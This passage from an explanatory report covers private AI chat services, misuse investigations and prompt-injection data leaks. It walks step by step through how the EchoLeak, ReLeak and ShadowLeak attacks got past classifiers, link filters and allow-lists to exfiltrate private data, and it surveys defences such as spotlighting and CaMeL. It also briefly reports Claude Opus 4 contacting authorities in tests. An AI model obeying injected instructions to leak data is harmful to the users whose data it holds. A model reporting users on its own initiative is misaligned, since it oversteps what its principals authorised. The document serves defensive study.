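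The reduction is real but small compared with the improvement between the two models, probably because attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to be good at those. Filtering seems to work better for narrow factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a fairly small model, which then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material. But the model could still use such information if a user supplied it in the prompt.

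Limits on what a model has learned apply equally on a laptop, on a sealed server and in an ordinary chatbot, because nobody has to read the conversation to enforce them. They also apply to every user, so a hospital's security team loses the same help as an attacker.

### What misuse investigations depend on

AI companies use stored conversations to investigate misuse, as their own reports show. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and prepare ransom demands. That November, it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, in which the AI did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a security company test its defences.

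Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days finding out how far the campaign went. It banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and informed the authorities. Under a scheme that gave it only a category and a severity level, Anthropic could still have closed the accounts, but it would not have known whom to warn, because the victims' names were in the conversations.

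Human reviewers also help when a request could have an innocent explanation. A prompt about breaking into a hospital network might come from a thief or from someone the hospital hired to test it. Reviewers can often tell which by reading the rest of the conversation. This can expose dishonest users and keep honest ones from losing their accounts.

When investigators discover a new method of attack, they can also search stored records for people who used it earlier and build a classifier to catch those who use it later, as Anthropic did after the extortion case. With Private Safety Processing, an automated system could in principle do some of this if the customer has kept the records, but Incognito Chat leaves nothing to search.

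A provider can sometimes link accounts without reading their conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to copy its models' abilities. It connected the accounts partly through internet addresses and other metadata. A business AI service that cannot read conversations could still collect much of this evidence, because it has to know whom to bill. Meta can collect less, because its relay hides the identity of the person making each request.

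It is hard to say how much protection would be lost overall, because the companies choose which cases to publish and do not report how many attacks they missed or how many innocent conversations their staff read. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. This shows that monitoring finds real abuse, but it does not show what share of the abuse is found.

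Being able to read conversations also does not guarantee that a company will act on them. After the killings at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026, relatives sued OpenAI, which had not referred the attacker's conversations to the police beforehand. Christakis and Swire point out that such lawsuits depend heavily on what the provider knew or should have known. A provider that can't read its users' chats faces much less liability because it has no record of what they said. It can still be blamed for designing the system badly, so Christakis and Swire expect accountability to shift towards the choice of classifiers and refusal rules.

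Providers have an uncomfortable incentive to seal chats so that they can't read them, because careful monitoring creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against the company. A company might therefore adopt sealed chats partly to protect itself, though users would still gain privacy. Police forces can fairly object that the provider is now producing answers it cannot inspect, whereas the provider of an ordinary encrypted messaging service doesn't write the messages it carries.

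### The checks that survive

A model has to process a request to answer it, so it can refuse the request wherever it runs. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said Incognito Chat would decline to answer problematic questions or steer the conversation elsewhere, according to ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*. If a user mentions suicide, for example, the model can suggest a helpline without notifying Meta.

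Separate classifiers can also run inside the sealed program and block answers from the main model. Christakis and Swire name three tools that they believe Meta uses for this, including Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content. They rely on a Meta page about Llama 3, an older model, so the current system may well use something else. Another of the three, CyberSec Eval 2, is a set of tests that developers would normally run before release to measure a model's behaviour.

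They also say that the service can temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get round the safeguards, without Meta seeing the conversation. That is plausible within one chat, because the model needs the earlier messages to follow the discussion. It is harder across chats because the sealed program erases its data, so a lasting count of failed attempts would have to be kept somewhere else. A count stored on the phone would be under the control of the person it is meant to restrain, and storing it on Meta's servers would require a way to recognise returning users.

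These checks fail in the same ways as in ordinary chatbots. They can miss a harmful purpose behind an ambiguous question or a piece of fiction, and users can disguise content to get past a monitor. An ordinary provider can find some of these failures later by reading conversations. A provider that can't read them has to rely on its own testing, user reports and perhaps total counts released by the sealed program. It can measure how often a classifier blocks people, but it will struggle to find out how often the classifier was right.

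Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that privacy technology can improve safety as well as privacy. The claim is reasonable for a customer who would otherwise insist on zero retention, since automated checks across many requests are better than checks on each one alone. It is much less convincing for an ordinary chatbot, where the provider already has all the records and would be giving some of them up.

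### Could the model report its user?

If Anna sends Ben something abusive in an encrypted messenger, Ben can report it. A private AI chat has no human recipient who could do the same. Users can send an exchange to Meta for review if they receive a dangerous or offensive answer, but they won't report a conversation in which they are planning a crime.

The model is the only participant besides the user, and it could in principle report what it has read. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or journalists in test scenarios that involved serious wrongdoing, gave it the means to send messages, and told it to act boldly.

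A provider that requires its model to report users' messages to it is monitoring those users, which would contradict a promise that nobody else can see the chat. Ben may also report a message he receives, but he decides that for himself, whereas the provider controls the model. A company could instead promise confidentiality with a stated exception for threats to life. Therapists in many places work under such an exception, and their patients can know about it before they speak.

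Reporting would also require the system to identify the user, which Incognito Chat is built to avoid. The phone could attach an encrypted identity that the provider could decrypt only after a report, much as Apple's abandoned photo scanner kept its vouchers encrypted until an account had enough matches. This design would raise many of the same objections as Apple's plan, including the risk that a government would add to the list of reportable subjects.

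Errors would be a serious problem even if the rule never changed. Real plans to hurt someone are rare, so most of the model's reports would probably be false alarms, as with scanning private messages for abuse. Someone would then have to read the reported conversations to find the real plans, and most of the people reported would have been writing fiction, venting anger or asking for help.

A gentler design would leave the decision with the user. The model could urge the user to call a helpline, or offer to contact a friend the user chose in advance. This might help people who are in danger or unsure what to do, without letting the provider read the conversation, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

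## When the AI that reads private content leaks it

If an assistant can contact others for its user, an attacker can exploit that ability to obtain private data. Suppose Ben's mail program has an AI assistant that reads his decrypted email and searches the hospital's files. An attacker sends him an email containing instructions for the assistant. When Ben next asks about suppliers' prices, the assistant reads that email along with Anna's contract and follows the attacker's instructions. Its answer includes an image on the attacker's web server, with the contract price written into the image's address. Ben's program requests the image to display it, and the attacker finds the price in the server's log.

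An AI that reads private content can leak it through prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker put in its input. The attacker only has to plant the text where the model will read it. The leak closely resembles EFAIL, in which a mail program joined decrypted text to an attacker's text and then requested a web address containing the decrypted text. In both cases, a program that can read the plaintext also processes an attacker's text and can make network requests.

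### Three conditions for a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an AI system: the system has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker may control, and it can communicate externally.

Removing any one of them prevents the leak. If Ben's assistant couldn't open the contract, it would have nothing worth stealing. If it read only text that Ben and his colleagues had written, an outsider couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't load images, open links or send messages, it couldn't send the price to an outsider. The defenses against EFAIL worked the same way. Taking the keys out of the mail program removed its access to private data, Thunderbird's refusal to decrypt partly encrypted messages kept the attacker's text separate from the secret, and blocking remote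 images cut off the network.

It is harder to be sure that a condition is gone. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) points out that the attacker's text can arrive in a web page, a shared document or the output of another program, and that images and audio can carry instructions too. Data can also leak in many ways. A tool that writes to a public website can leak it directly, and even a harmless tool can leak one bit if the attacker can see whether the assistant used it.

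An inbox meets the first two conditions by itself, because it holds both private letters and messages from strangers. People also want an assistant that can act on their mail, which usually means communicating with someone. In Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*, a company representative says the documents that make an AI system useful can also expose it to attack, and calls this "a fundamental trade-off."

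Cutting off the network prevents data theft, but an attacker's email could still make the assistant tell Ben that Anna's company has a new bank account.

### How EchoLeak worked

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that when an employee asks a question, it searches their mail, files and chats for relevant passages and gives these to a language model with the question. Only employees can use an organisation's Copilot, but anyone can email a mailbox it searches.

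Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found the flaw in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack with four stages:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business instructions. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee asks Copilot about something at work, and the search retrieves the email together with internal material.
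3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer containing an image. The image's web address includes the most sensitive text the model can find.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and sends out the text with the request.

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack that put data from the inbox into a link. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

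EchoLeak had to get past other defences after the classifier. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. That alone would have allowed another one-click attack. Images load without a click, but Copilot's web page accepted them only from an approved list of sites. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on that list that would fetch any outside address. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed it on to the attacker.

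The third condition was missing until the researchers found that service. The approved list had blocked the leak until then, but one insecure service on the list was enough to allow it.

The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever emails, files and Teams messages Copilot had retrieved. The email could contain an instruction not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have little sign of where the strange answer had come from. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

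### How Microsoft fixed it

The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought the repair was very slow, partly because the problem was so new. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

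The entry in GCVE's public database (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the flaw could do harm beyond the component that contained it, and NIST did not. Microsoft's judgment seems better, since the fault was in how Copilot handled an email but could leak data from files and chats elsewhere.

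Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and images from incoming mail, and it reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in certain situations. The second change addresses the cause more directly, but if the hospital uses it, Copilot may be unable to answer a question about Anna's contract, because Anna is an outsider.

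### New leaks in 2026

Researchers found more ways to make Copilot leak in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security company Varonis. The attack combined malicious links with changes to the assistant's persistent memory. Memory makes an injection more dangerous because planted text can affect later conversations, when the user may have forgotten the link. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its servers.

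On 3 December, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato, disclosed three more attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that use emails to steal data. The victim only had to make an ordinary request that led Copilot to search the mailbox (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026).

The three attacks leaked data through different channels: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft released its fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

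*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato knew of no affected customers, but that its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, the complaint has some support. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and protecting against the whole class, yet one of the new attacks again used an image address.

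No victims are known, but an organisation may not be able to see such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email made the assistant search the user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not record it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and no victims of that attack are known either.

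### Why an integrity check can't help

The cryptographic fix for EFAIL has no equivalent for prompt injection. Authenticated encryption lets Ben's program reject an altered message, but in an EchoLeak attack the attacker writes the email and could sign it under their own name, so there is no alteration to detect.

The difficulty begins after delivery. An assistant's answer y comes from a single calculation:

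y = M(s ‖ u ‖ e)

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved email as one text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) explains that a language model cannot tell which parts of this text came from which source. The developer can label the email as coming from outside, and a signature can prove that the label is true. But the model processes the label as more text, and nothing in its computation guarantees that it will answer the user's question and ignore instructions in the email.

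Database developers solved a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a badly written program runs it. A better program sends its own command separately from the typed text, so the database never treats that text as a command. Reddy and Gujral note that natural language lacks the fixed structure needed for reliable checks of this kind.

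Even a perfect reader would have trouble telling information from instructions by the words alone. If Anna writes "please return the signed copy by Friday", her sentence is information when Ben asks the assistant for a summary, but an instruction when he tells it to do what Anna wants. Her words and signature are the same in both cases, and only Ben's request differs.

Prompt injection is also easier to start than EFAIL, because the attacker needs only Ben's email address and not a stolen ciphertext, and it can expose much more than one old message. But the company running a hosted assistant can fix it for every customer at once, while EFAIL required dozens of developers to write fixes and millions of users to install them.

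End-to-end encryption stops an assistant without Ben's private key from leaking the contract, but it also stops a gateway without the key from searching his mail for hidden instructions. If the assistant can read decrypted mail, the search for instructions has to happen after decryption too.

### Filters, permissions and approval

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

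Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed, is a probabilistic defence. The developer marks outside text by putting random symbols around it, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding it in a form the model can still read. The developer then tells the model to ignore any instructions in the marked text. Microsoft says the three versions differ in how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the model's task. Prompt Shields, another probabilistic defence, is a classifier trained on known injection methods.

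Several filters in a row offer less protection than their individual error rates suggest. For example, if an attack has to pass three filters that each miss 5% of attempts, and the misses are independent, only one random attempt in 8,000 gets through all three. But an attacker who can see which filter stopped an attempt can work on one filter at a time, which takes about 20 attempts per filter, or 60 in total. Aim's researchers found a way past each of Copilot's defences in turn. Attackers may also be persistent. A public contest that Microsoft ran to test such defences attracted more than 800 participants and produced over 370,000 prompts.

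Microsoft therefore advises designers to expect some injections to succeed and to limit the damage. An administrator can stop Copilot from summarising files with a certain sensitivity label, which protects those files whatever instructions an email contains, but staff then can't get summaries of them. Blocking outside images and links in answers is also deterministic, as long as the block covers every way of writing them and every service on the approved list.

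A program can also ask the user before it acts. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. This works well if the user can see what data is about to be sent. In the 2024 attack that needed a click, the link contained stolen data in invisible characters, so looking at it carefully would not have helped. Frequent requests for approval also make an assistant much less convenient.

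### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the decision about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to send Chloe the price in Anna's contract:

1. A "privileged" model sees Ben's request but not the contract. It writes a short program that finds the contract, extracts the price and emails it to Chloe.
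2. A "quarantined" model reads the contract and returns the price. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. Before each use of a tool, it checks a set of rules and allows or refuses the action.

Instructions in the contract can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the contract. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this separation isn't enough, since an attacker may still be able to change the data that a legitimate step uses. For example, if Ben had asked the assistant to send the price to the address given in the contract, the attacker could have supplied that address.

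CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. A simple rule for sending a value v to a recipient r would be:

allow send(v, r) only if r ∈ Readers(v)

When only hospital staff may read the price, the interpreter does not send it to an outside address, however persuasive the attacker's text is. The rule doesn't check whether the price is correct, so a malicious document could still make the quarantined model return a false figure, which Chloe would receive.

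Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data AI agents read while they work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports on CaMeL's usefulness, but describes some loss of it, which it calls "comparatively modest". It found CaMeL substantially more secure than spotlighting, limiting which tools the model can use, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

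These results deserve more weight than a similar score for a filter would, because a filter that stops every attack in a benchmark may fail against new wording, while CaMeL's rules don't depend on wording. But somebody has to write those rules correctly. If the hospital's rules are too loose, data can still leave, and if they are too strict, the interpreter will block ordinary work.

The design suits requests whose steps are clear in advance. A request like "Deal with whatever came in overnight" is much harder, because the assistant can't plan the work until it has read the mail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the design will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning won't remove this difficulty entirely.

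### A classifier or an assistant as the inspector

Any AI inspector has to read what attackers write, which is one condition for a leak. An inspector of private mail meets another, because it has access to private data. Its designers can still keep it off the network, which is easy for a classifier that only returns a label but nearly impossible for an assistant whose job is to send messages and open web pages.

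EchoLeak allows a rough comparison of two AI systems that read the same malicious email. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier and then caused Copilot to leak private data. Both systems failed, but the classifier had no way to leak anything itself.

A narrow classifier can itself be a language model. It is safer because the software around it gives it no tools and accepts only a few fixed labels as output. An attacker who completely controls the classifier can make it pass an infected contract or block a harmless one. Both failures are serious for the hospital, but neither sends Anna's price to a competitor.

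Some information can still escape through the verdict. Suppose an attacker replies to a long email thread, and the classifier reads the reply together with the private messages quoted below it. Text in the reply might make the classifier choose its label according to something in those messages. If the attacker can tell whether the mail system blocked the reply, the label has leaked a little of the thread. An output with k possible values can reveal at most log₂ k bits each time:

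| What the attacker can observe | Most it can reveal per message |
|---|---|
| "Safe" or "unsafe" | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 9,999 | About 13 bits |
| A written reason of 200 characters | About 1,300 bits |
| An assistant's emails and web requests | No fixed limit |

A random eight-character password contains about 53 bits. Stealing it would take at least 53 yes-or-no labels or four scores, but a single written reason could contain the whole password. A real attack would probably need many more messages than these minimums because the classifier wouldn't follow the attacker's instructions perfectly.

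Attackers usually can't see scores and reasons, but operators often store them to investigate incidents and handle complaints. Microsoft's customers, for instance, can view alerts from Prompt Shields in a security portal. A log that quotes the suspicious passage creates another copy of private text, which may last longer than the original and have more readers.

The log can also give the inspector a route to the network. If an administrator's screen shows the inspector's written reason as a formatted page and loads its images, an attacker's text could cause data to leak through the image requests, as in EchoLeak. Showing logs as plain text prevents this. An inspector that opens links to test them has a similar problem, as the link-checking products behind mail gateways showed.

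An operator can reduce these leaks by having the classifier process one message at a time, without quoted text or memory, and by storing only the label. These limits also make the classifier less effective. A fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details may look normal by itself, but an assistant could catch it by comparing it with earlier invoices or checking the supplier's website.

One compromise is to let the classifier screen everything and pass the few suspicious messages to an assistant that can search old mail but cannot communicate externally. That assistant would read an unusually high share of hostile text, and some attackers would try to get their messages flagged to reach it.
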